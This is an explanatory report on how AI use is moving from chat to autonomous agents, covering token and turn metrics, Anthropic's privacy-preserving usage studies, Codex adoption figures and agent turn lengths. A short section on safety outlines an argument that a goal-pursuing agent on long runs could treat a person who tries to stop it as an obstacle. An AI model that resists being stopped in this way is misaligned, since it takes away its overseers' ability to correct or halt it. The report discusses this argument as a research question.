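# The shift from chat to autonomous AI agents: usage data and projections

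## What is an autonomous agent workload, and how can its share be counted?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. Most people first used these models through chat, where the model answers a message and does nothing more until the person types again. People now also use the same models as agents. An agent is a model that software supplies with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and calls repeatedly, so that it takes actions and reacts to their results. One instruction to an agent can start minutes or hours of work without anyone typing again.

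Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, broadly defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The narrower definition, which requires a loop, is more useful for counting because the loop is what makes agent use so much heavier than chat. The loop is also why there are several correct but widely different answers to how much of AI use is now agent use.

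### One coding request, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026) traces a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model and gets a reply, which counts as one model call. This first reply contains a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command (one tool call), adds the file's text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next reply may request another tool call, perhaps to edit the file, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains only a message for the user.

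A turn is everything an agent does between one human input and the agent's next stop. A plain chat exchange is a turn with one model call and no tool calls, while Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If the user then says that something is missing from the result, a new turn begins with the whole history still attached. A session is a connected series of turns by one user on one piece of work.

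Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the software has to resend the entire conversation each time. If a file is added to the prompt in the second call, the model processes it again in every later call. Providers charge much less for these repeated, or cached, tokens, but token counts still include them.

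*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the logs of 43 developers who used Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. One user request led on average to 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes of work. The median model call reread about 119,000 tokens of history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Two other datasets have similar averages. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, contains 2 million tool calls for 229,000 prompts, or about nine per prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about 10 actions per prompt across some 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

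A few very long turns raise these averages considerably. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request needed two tool calls, and at least a quarter of requests needed none. A fair amount of the use of agent products is therefore effectively chat. The term agentic workload is better kept for use in which a model makes many calls and tool uses for one instruction. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a workload by its incoming requests, the tools and environments available, the models used, and the structure that determines what runs next. An autonomous run is a narrower category, a stretch of agent work with no human input between its start and its stop. A turn in which the user approves every command is therefore agentic but not autonomous.

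### Subagents, and runs that no person starts

An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own prompt, tools and permissions. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the subagent works separately and returns only a summary, which keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation. The subagent also makes its own model calls, so a single request from a person can start several loops.

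Some agent runs start without anyone typing a prompt at that moment. Anthropic lets Claude Code users save a prompt that runs on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a code repository. In one documented use, a monitoring tool detects too many errors and starts the agent, which examines the failure, compares it with recent code changes and drafts a fix for an engineer to review. The agent runs on remote servers, so it can work while the user's laptop is closed.

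The share of such starts depends heavily on the product. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers sessions of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent from May 2025 to September 2026. Most sessions began with a person's comment, review, assigned issue or prompt. Failed automated workflows started 1.9% of sessions, and security, quality or coverage alerts started 0.3%. Scheduled runs are part of a leftover category of 0.1%. A further 10.8% of sessions came through programming interfaces, chat and outside services, a category that mixes human and automatic starts. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share in a two-week trace from a large platform for general-purpose agents, where automated activation began 35.8% of 1.42 million tasks. It defines a task as a unit of work with one goal, which is close to a turn. The platform handles office work and automated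 operations as well as code, which probably explains much of the gap.

The automated tasks were also lighter. Their median model call took in 27,400 tokens, compared with 52,000 for user-started tasks, and the median task lasted 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.1. Many repeated often, and 88.3% of recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically ran again within half an hour. Automated tasks made up a third of the platform's tasks but therefore likely used well under a third of its tokens.

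### The units of counting

The agent share can depend heavily on the unit counted. In an invented example, 95 of 100 people chat, making 10 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. The other 5 each run an agent that makes 200 model calls of 30,000 tokens. Agent users are then 5% of the people but account for about 97% of the tokens.

| Unit (invented example) | Chat | Agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
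| People | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Model calls | 950 | 1,000 | about 51% |
| Tokens | 950,000 | 30,000,000 | about 97% |

The example's numbers are made up, but real logs provide a partial check. Its 30,000 tokens per call is low compared with the median input of 70,000 tokens on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, and the median was higher still among the developers in *TraceLab*. Its 200 calls per agent user is high compared with *TraceLab* sessions, which had a median of about 16 calls and a mean of 84. With 16 calls per agent user, the agents' share of calls falls from 51% to 8%, while their share of tokens falls only to 72%.

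The token share also has a weakness, because it depends on the ratio between an agent user's consumption and a chat user's, which the example sets at 600. In June 2025 Willison quoted much lower ratios from Anthropic, whose agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats and whose multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. At those ratios, the example's five agent users would account for 17% or 44% of tokens. Heavy coding use in 2026 is nearer the example's invented ratio, since the mean *TraceLab* session took in about 13 million tokens, twice what each agent user consumes in the example.

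The agents' share of tokens also depends on whether the count covers text read or text written. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) reports that coding agents read about 355 tokens for each one they write, compared with single-digit ratios for chat. If every chat exchange and every agent call in the example writes 200 tokens, the agents' share of written tokens is 51%, the same as their share of calls. Nearly all of the jump to 97% therefore comes from rereading.

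The remaining units have peculiarities of their own:

- **Sessions** are close to what people mean by "a use" of AI, but their boundaries depend on the software that logs them. *AgentLogs* has a spike in late 2025 in which 35,080 of 54,299 sessions over two weeks were code-review requests, apparently because GitHub briefly recorded those as agent sessions. Sessions also differ enormously in size. On the platform in Zheng and colleagues' study, the largest 5% made 56.1% of all model calls.
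- **Tool calls** are of little use for comparing agents with chat, since plain chat makes none. They can show what agents do, with a tilt toward long jobs: an agent that edits fifty files counts fifty times.
- **Money** reflects what customers will pay for, and the discount on cached tokens pulls the agents' share of a bill below their share of tokens. Averages again mislead. At list prices a *TraceLab* session cost $9.70 on average and $0.61 at the median.
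- **Running time** comes closest to the everyday idea of a machine working alone, yet much of it can be waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code records from companies, counts active minutes separately from minutes on the clock. One of its agents ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Chang and colleagues found production sessions that sat idle for minutes to hours between steps.

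Finally, a count of people measures how widely agents have spread but barely reflects how heavily people use them. It also has no obvious way to include runs that start automatically on a schedule.

### Why the share matters for safety

Some arguments about the risks of AI apply mainly to long autonomous runs. A long task in a changing environment involves unforeseen obstacles, so a system that reliably finishes such tasks has to keep adjusting its actions to reach the same outcome. This looks like pursuing a goal, whatever is happening inside the system. The outcome may differ from the one its developers intended, and the system could then treat a person who tries to stop it as another obstacle. If this is right, goal-directed behaviour should appear mostly in long runs and seldom in answers to single messages, so exposure to these risks depends on how common long runs are.

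The argument is contested. A system might be very good at proposing the next step toward any outcome a user names without having a lasting aim of its own. Developers might also train agents on short steps that people have reviewed, and get systems that complete long tasks without pursuing any distant result. Usage data cannot settle this because they don't measure how models behave during long runs. They can measure exposure, meaning how many long runs take place, with what tools and under how much human attention. The number and length of autonomous runs are better measures of exposure than the number of people or tokens, though they are harder to get.

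### Three kinds of evidence

Usage studies come from companies that run AI products, and each covers only the company's own traffic. They can show what people ask for, how much they hand over and when they interrupt. In Anthropic's studies, a model classifies transcripts and the researchers see only aggregated results. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the researchers cannot check the classifications by reading the transcripts. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session, but it cannot reliably group requests to its API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model, into sessions. It therefore analyses API tool calls one by one and cannot see any human review that happens later in a customer's system. The study of 400,000 sessions covers only interactive use, and Anthropic describes the non-interactive use it leaves out as "a substantial share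 of activity". That excluded use would include runs that no person starts.

Traffic counts come from services that carry or host model calls. An API router such as OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, so its records cover multiple providers, unlike one company's usage study. But agent use has to be inferred from those records. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, tracks the rise of what it calls agentic inference through proxies, including tool use, request length, the amount of programming and the share of tokens going to reasoning models, which generate working text before they answer. Each proxy can mislead. A very long request, for example, may come from an agent or from a person who has pasted in a report. An operator that also hosts the agent software, as in Zheng and colleagues' study, can link calls to sessions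 and to whatever started them, but only for its own customers.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone sets it a task. The best-known series, from the research group METR, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a person would need. The models work in an idealised setting with no human interaction or real-world consequences, so the tests can reveal abilities that few users call on, and they do not measure how often people assign such work. Time horizons also do not measure how long an agent runs. A task that takes a person five hours may take an agent far less, and a turn that lasts an hour may contain very little difficult work.

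## What do privacy-preserving usage studies show about how much people delegate?

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that Anthropic uses for its usage studies. A model classifies the conversations, and researchers see only aggregated results. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. The company's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, takes the same approach.

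### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Researchers can use Clio to study what tasks people bring to Claude. It takes a random sample of conversations and records several attributes of each, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Ordinary software can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants done, with instructions to leave out private details.

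Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A standard clustering algorithm groups the answers by these numbers, and a model reads some answers from each group and writes a title and a summary. A large sample produces thousands of groups, so Clio nests narrow ones, such as help with writing a dark comedy, inside broad ones, such as writing assistance.

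Before analysts see any of this, Clio drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and deletes any group whose description contains private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited the output for 5,000 conversations, they found no groups with private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to run it often.

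Some questions need no clustering. When the model picks from a fixed list of answers, the system adds up its choices. The automation and augmentation shares in the Economic Index come from such counts, so they depend on how well the model classifies each conversation and not on how conversations are grouped.

### Errors that are hard to catch

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. Clio identified the correct topic category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that these accuracy figures do not extend to questions about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which the original tests did not cover. Assessing how far a person delegated a task requires judging how the work was divided, which is probably harder than identifying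 a topic.

The appendix describes several kinds of error. A model that must judge every conversation will do so even when there is almost no evidence. The Economic Index reduces this problem by allowing the answer "neither", which applied to 3% of chat conversations in November 2025. Group descriptions also tend to overstate problems, and can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Roughly 3% of conversations do not clearly match their group's description, and two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation goes into a single group, although about 10% of conversations in Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, cover several topics.

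Such errors are hard to catch because researchers cannot check a label against the transcript. Anthropic (2026) found this when it let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld one whole set of results from a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had distorted them, and subtler distortions would be much harder to notice.

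Researchers have partial substitutes for reading the data. In a study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changed code. For some newer measures of chat, Anthropic compared the model's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted as feedback, and it describes those measures as directionally accurate but not exact. A thirty-point difference between two products is therefore more reliable than a change of three or four points between two reports.

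### Automation and augmentation in chat and on the API

The Economic Index sorts conversations by how the person and the model divide the work. It counts directive use and feedback loops as automation. In directive use, a person hands over a task, such as translating a document, and the model completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the person also hands over the task but sends corrections along the way. In augmentation, which is more collaborative, the person works through a task with the model, asks for an explanation, or asks for feedback on their own work.

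| Date of sample | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |

The August figures come from Anthropic's September 2025 report, the first in the series to cover the API as well as chat. In August, automation overtook augmentation in chat. Directive use had grown from 27% of conversations in January to 39%, which Anthropic took as a sign that people were increasingly handing over whole tasks. By November, directive use had dropped back to 32%, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report.

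Anthropic suggests that new product features, including file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged collaboration. But part of the change could come from how it was measured. Anthropic switched to a newer labelling model between the two reports, and although it says such switches usually have modest effects, the change was only four points. The November sample also covered a single week, so anything unusual about that week would look like a trend.

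Anthropic's March 2026 report covers a week in February 2026 and finds that augmentation in chat had risen slightly again. Chat therefore shows no steady move towards delegation, even while the use of coding agents grew quickly. One reason is that some of the work most suited to agents was leaving chat. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, while coding traffic grew on the API. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the November shift towards augmentation appeared across many kinds of task. But it does make the chat figures weak evidence of how much people delegate after moving to another product.

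The API figures measure automation, which is not the same as agent use. In the January report's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because the user hands over the whole task, but the model has very little to decide. Much API traffic is like this, such as companies' requests to sort emails into categories or draft replies. Chat scored higher on average than the API on a separate measure of how much the user left the model to decide, even though far less chat use counted as automation. The 77% figure shows that businesses mostly used the API to get tasks done without discussion, not how much API traffic came from agents.

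### Why automation on the API fell

According to the March report, the automated share of API traffic "decreased sharply" in the February 2026 sample, while augmentation rose slightly. Since every call is automation, augmentation or neither, the share in neither category must have grown by nearly as much as automation fell. If businesses had simply started to collaborate more with the model, augmentation should have risen by about as much as automation fell.

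A change in the traffic is a more likely cause. Each API record in these samples is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. By February, a large share of the sampled traffic came from Claude Code, which splits a coding job into many small calls. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, an average request set off about nine calls, and only the first follows directly from a person's instruction. A later call, classified on its own, may contain no sign of a person either delegating or collaborating.

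If an extra fifth of the February sample consisted of such fragments, and none of them fitted either label, automation would fall from 75% to 60%. Augmentation would also shrink by a fifth, but it actually rose. Splitting can explain both changes only if the classifier labelled some fragments as augmentation. This is plausible, since a series of edits, test results and further edits looks a lot like working through a task together.

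The amount of coding on the API fits the explanation less well. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API records in August 2025 and 46% in November. The March report says their share had grown by 14% since August, which would put it at about 50% in February if the increase is proportional. Four more points of coding since November could lower the automation share by only about three points. For the effect to be large, Claude Code calls must also have replaced other coding traffic that the classifier could label more easily, or been counted under other occupations.

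There is also little sign that customers were delegating less. The shares of two heavily automated API uses, sales outreach and market monitoring for trading, at least doubled between November and February. Claude Code users, whose data cover whole sessions rather than fragments, also moved towards handing over more of the job. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%.

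Splitting is probably a large part of the explanation, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main part. The March report discusses split calls, but to explain why API traffic did not become more concentrated in a few tasks. Comparing the November and February samples without any Claude Code calls would give a much clearer answer. When a study counts single calls, an increase in agent use can lower the measured rate of automation.

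### The same task in different products

Anthropic's June 2026 report compares whole sessions, using data from spring 2026. It rates autonomy, meaning how much the model gets to decide on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations score low because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations score high because the user leaves many choices to the model.

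For 26 of the 31 types of output compared, autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The average gap was 0.37 points, and the gap for scripts and short pieces of code was 0.53. About two thirds of the average gap arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code. The rest came from differences in what people made with each product.

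People can delegate much more of the same task in one product than in another, and blog posts show this difference most clearly. People made similar requests in Claude Code as in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

A gap of 0.37 is small on a scale that spans four points, and a model assigned the ratings. But the comparison probably understates the difference between agents and chat, because Anthropic groups Cowork, which is also an agent, with chat. The Decoder describes an analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, in which business operations and text-based work made up about half of all use and software development only a small part. So some of the "chat" use in the comparison is people delegating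 office work to an agent.

The product seems to matter more than the model in explaining the gap. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among those that used Sonnet, a less expensive class. A product with access to a person's files can collect background material that a chat user would have to paste in, and it can continue to the next step without waiting for a reply.

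The comparison does not prove that moving a person from chat to Claude Code would make them delegate more. People choose their tools, and somebody who opens a coding agent to write an article may already have notes and a detailed plan, and may not want to discuss the draft. An experiment that randomly assigned people to products would separate the effect of the product from the effect of who chooses it. The result still matters for forecasts of agent use, because if the product accounts for much of the difference, delegation can rise quickly when people switch products, even while models improve slowly.

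### Handing over the work but keeping the decisions

People can delegate a lot of work with a single prompt and still make the important choices themselves. For its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

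The number of actions per prompt also varied with who made the decisions. When users kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, each prompt led to about eight actions. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, so that it chose what to do as well as how to do it, each prompt led to about 16.

An outside group, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found a similar pattern in chat when it used Anthropic's tool to study about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Yet more than half of the conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The lab had expected people to keep more of that work for themselves. These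 findings also depend on a model's labels, and people who asked for legal or financial guidance, where such tasks were most common, may not have acted on the answer.

Evidence on whether experienced users delegate more seems contradictory. In the March report, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely to hand over tasks with a simple directive, and more likely to iterate. This contradicted Anthropic's earlier suggestion that automated use might be a sign of experience. In Claude Code, by contrast, experts at a task got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each prompt, compared with about five actions and 600 words for novices.

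The two studies measured different kinds of experience. One used time since joining, which reflects familiarity with Claude, though early users also differ from later ones in other ways. The other used a rating of people's knowledge of the particular task in Claude Code, which the model infers partly from how precisely they frame their instructions. An expert may therefore return to the agent several times and still get a lot of work from each prompt, so the number of exchanges in a session is a poor guide to how much of the work the person has delegated.

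Delegation also varies by gender. In May and June 2026, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users, 12% of them women, to samples of their sessions. After an adjustment for occupation, the share of women's sessions that were in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, and the share that were automated was 7.3 points lower. The survey covered only regular Claude users who chose to reply, so it doesn't measure the size of these gaps in the wider population.

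### How many people use agents at all

Anthropic's sessions come largely from people who have chosen an AI product with a technical following. OpenAI serves a much broader public, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses its data to compare Codex with ChatGPT. The researchers also used automated classifiers instead of reading the messages. Their figures cover everyone who used either product in the 28 days to June 11, 2026.

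| Population, June 2026 | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals on personal plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Members of outside organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | almost all | 99.8% |

Among customers of the same company in the same month, agent use was rare when measured by people but dominant when measured by tokens. In outside organizations, about one active user in six had used Codex, but it produced almost two thirds of the text. These percentages imply that the average Codex user got about ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average active user got from ChatGPT. For individuals, the ratio was at least 20. These shares exclude the text that models reread, so they almost certainly understate Codex's share of all tokens.

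A breakdown by job shows how a few heavy users produce this result. Codex accounted for 26.8% of output tokens for the average engineer in an outside organization, but 88.3% for all engineers combined. The first figure weights everyone equally, including the many who had not used Codex at all, while the second gives more weight to those who used it most. In legal jobs the corresponding figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Agents can therefore write most of the AI output of an organization's engineers even if its typical engineer still works mainly through chat.

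People use both Codex and ChatGPT for conversation and for tasks that involve tools. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, such as web search or code execution. Because so many more individuals use ChatGPT, it probably handled more of their tool-using turns than Codex did. A single web search is not an agentic workload, but the figure of under 1% is best read as the share who used a dedicated agent product.

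That share was growing quickly. Codex's weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, doubling about every two months. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that the share of active users on Codex in outside organizations had been barely above zero in August 2025. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of people using Codex at its enterprise customers rose 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering between February and the report's summer edition. The figures for legal jobs suggest that the larger multiples partly reflect very low starting points.

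The Next Web objects that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product. This is a fair reason for caution about the choice of measures, and particularly about using OpenAI's own staff as a preview of other workplaces, since those staff have no usage limits, receive training and know the models unusually well. *Enterprise signals* gives the same figure as the paper for Codex's share of enterprise output tokens, 64%, but it also draws on OpenAI's records, so it is not independent confirmation. However, OpenAI published that fewer than one in a hundred individual users had tried Codex in the past month, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to promote the product.

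The low figure also fits what most people want from a chatbot. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study that Johnston and colleagues summarise, nearly half of all prompts asked for information or advice, and fewer asked ChatGPT to produce something. In Anthropic's spring 2026 data from chat and Cowork, the most common output was an explanation, at 17% of conversations. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Someone who wants to understand a medical term or choose a film has little use for a model that can edit files for an hour.

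Agents that work in a web browser may appeal more to this group because they require no programming knowledge. Johnston and colleagues cite two studies of products from Perplexity, an AI search company. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that early users of its browser agent used it for a broad mix of tasks, including shopping, travel, learning and office work. In 2026 they compared matched tasks in Perplexity's search product and its more autonomous product, Computer. Computer did substantially more of the work, took less time and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. Both studies cover people who had already chosen to use an agent, so they are better evidence of what agents might be used for outside software than of how many people want one.

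Company logs can also misclassify people who use several companies' tools. Somebody who chats with ChatGPT and writes code with Claude Code appears only as a chat user in OpenAI's data. A survey can avoid this by asking about all the tools a person uses. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, only 20% had adopted coding agents. Social scientists often write code to analyse data, so they have more use for such agents than most people do, yet chatbot users still outnumbered agent users by about four to one.

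## How long do agents run before a person steps in?

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's February 2026 study, which timed each turn from when the model started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Over several months the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable.

The longest turns became much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes, according to the study.

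These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out runs started on a schedule or by another program. They also don't strictly measure time without human involvement. Anthropic does not list a permission request among the reasons a turn ends, and Claude Code by default requires the user to approve each action. A ten-minute turn may therefore include several minutes spent waiting for someone to approve a command.

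### How much of the running time is in long turns

A percentile of turn length doesn't measure how much of the total running time comes from long turns. Suppose that 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes. The median is 45 seconds and the long turn is 0.1% of turns, but it accounts for nearly 6% of the running time. If it lasted 25 minutes, it would account for about 3%. An increase from 25 to 45 minutes, like the one Anthropic observed, would nearly double the long turn's share of running time, while the median would stay the same and the average would rise by about one second.

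Real logs contain many turns of intermediate length, which makes the difference between counting turns and measuring time much larger. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 38 seconds, but the average was 4.3 minutes. One request in ten took more than 6.4 minutes, and one in a hundred took more than 43.9 minutes. The faster half of requests therefore used at most 7% of the total running time, while the slowest tenth used at least a third. A random minute of agent activity would probably fall in a run much longer than the typical request.

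Tool calls took about 60% of that running time and model output about 41%, with a slight overlap. Only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of all tool time. Some of these longer calls were test suites or long experiments. Others were questions to the user, which Claude Code also handles as tool calls, so some of the running time was spent waiting for a person.

### Why the median can stand still while people delegate more

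Anthropic says it would expect a stable median from a fast-growing product, because new users are less likely to give the agent much freedom. As a simplified example, suppose Claude Code has 100 users in October, half new and half experienced, who all take the same number of turns. If 60% of new users' turns and 40% of experienced users' turns last less than 45 seconds, then half of all turns do, so the median is 45 seconds.

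By January, the 50 new users have become experienced and 100 more people have joined. Half the users are again new, and the median turn is still 45 seconds. But 50 people now delegate longer turns than they did in October, and nobody delegates shorter ones.

Growth in users can also lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length, even if no one changes their habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If the new users took as many turns as the existing users, but none longer than 45 minutes, the share of turns above that length would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Anthropic offers this as one possible reason for the dip after mid-January. Another is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

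The example shows only that growth could hide an increase in delegation. To find out whether it did, Anthropic would have to group users by when they joined and track how each group's turn lengths change with experience. Without that comparison, the rise at the 99.9th percentile could also come from a small group of extreme users whose habits are a poor guide to everyone else's.

Better models may also have contributed to the rise, but Anthropic argues that they cannot be the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new release. It suggests that people also came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. It therefore thinks models can handle more autonomy than they get, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. The smooth rise is weak evidence for this, since people may take weeks to switch to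 a new model and learn what it can do. *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, from the newsletter Latent Space, also reads the chart as showing a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, after the January dip, which would link at least some of the change to a model.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because the same work can take different amounts of time. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as quickly. It would shorten a 45-minute turn to about 34 minutes if the turn had the same mix of model and tool time as the requests in Zhu and colleagues' logs. Subagents can have a larger effect. If they run three 15-minute jobs in parallel, the work takes 15 minutes instead of 45. Both changes shorten turns, so delegation may have grown faster than turn length. A slow test suite, however, lengthens a turn even if the user delegates no more work.

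### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Anthropic's data, more experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without asking permission. People with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting, called full auto-approve, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Growing trust is one explanation, but the people who reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day by mid-February 2026. They may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the increase may come from people who had always wanted the agent to work more independently and eventually changed the default setting. Even among the heavy users, more than half of sessions may have involved some manual approval.

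Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. This fits with the increase in auto-approve, because someone who approves every action can refuse the next one, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It also acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input however the agent was supervised.

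Interruptions are only a rough measure of monitoring, because they don't always mean that a person was watching closely and caught a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped itself was to offer a choice between approaches, at 35%. Another 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong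 moments. Still, longer turns are not always a sign of a better agent, because each question ends a turn, and an agent that checks with its user at sensible points will have shorter turns than one that guesses and carries on.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Interruptions rise as users gain experience, but the two figures probably count different things. At a rate of 9% of turns, 5.4 interruptions would take about 60 turns, so either the internal sessions were very long or "interventions" included other human input, such as follow-up instructions. The fall is also an average across one company's staff while the models were improving, so it doesn't show how any individual's supervision changed with experience.

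### More work from each instruction

Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which runs to April 2026, reports actions and output but not how long turns lasted, so it cannot extend the earlier curve beyond February. A faster model would not automatically reduce the amount of work done per turn, however. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words in each. The average prompt led to about 10 actions, but some led to more than 100.

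Experts got more than twice as many actions per prompt as novices, but much of that gap came from the kinds of sessions they had. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-level expertise scale added about 9% more actions, or about 41% from novice to expert. People who understand a task therefore still seem to get longer stretches of work from an agent.

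Novices may have good reason to delegate less at a time. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code changes. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons do not prove that expertise causes success, because the model rated both from the same transcript.

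The results also give some support to the idea that new users hold the median down. If people who know less about their tasks kept joining, their shorter chains of actions would offset longer ones from other users. But this evidence is only suggestive, because someone new to Claude Code may know the task well.

### Independent measurements

Jellyfish Research provides the closest outside check, using companies' Claude Code records up to late April 2026. Its figures for typical use look similar, but its distribution has a much longer tail.

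| Data | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: interactive Claude Code turns, to early 2026 | about 45 seconds | – | about 42 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research: Claude Code at companies, to late April 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues: requests from 43 developers, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | – |

Jellyfish's median of one minute adds little because one minute is the shortest time its method can record. Jellyfish divides time into whole minutes and adds one to the difference between the start and the end, so a five-second turn counts as one minute. The result is consistent with Anthropic's median, but it would also be consistent with a median of 20 seconds.

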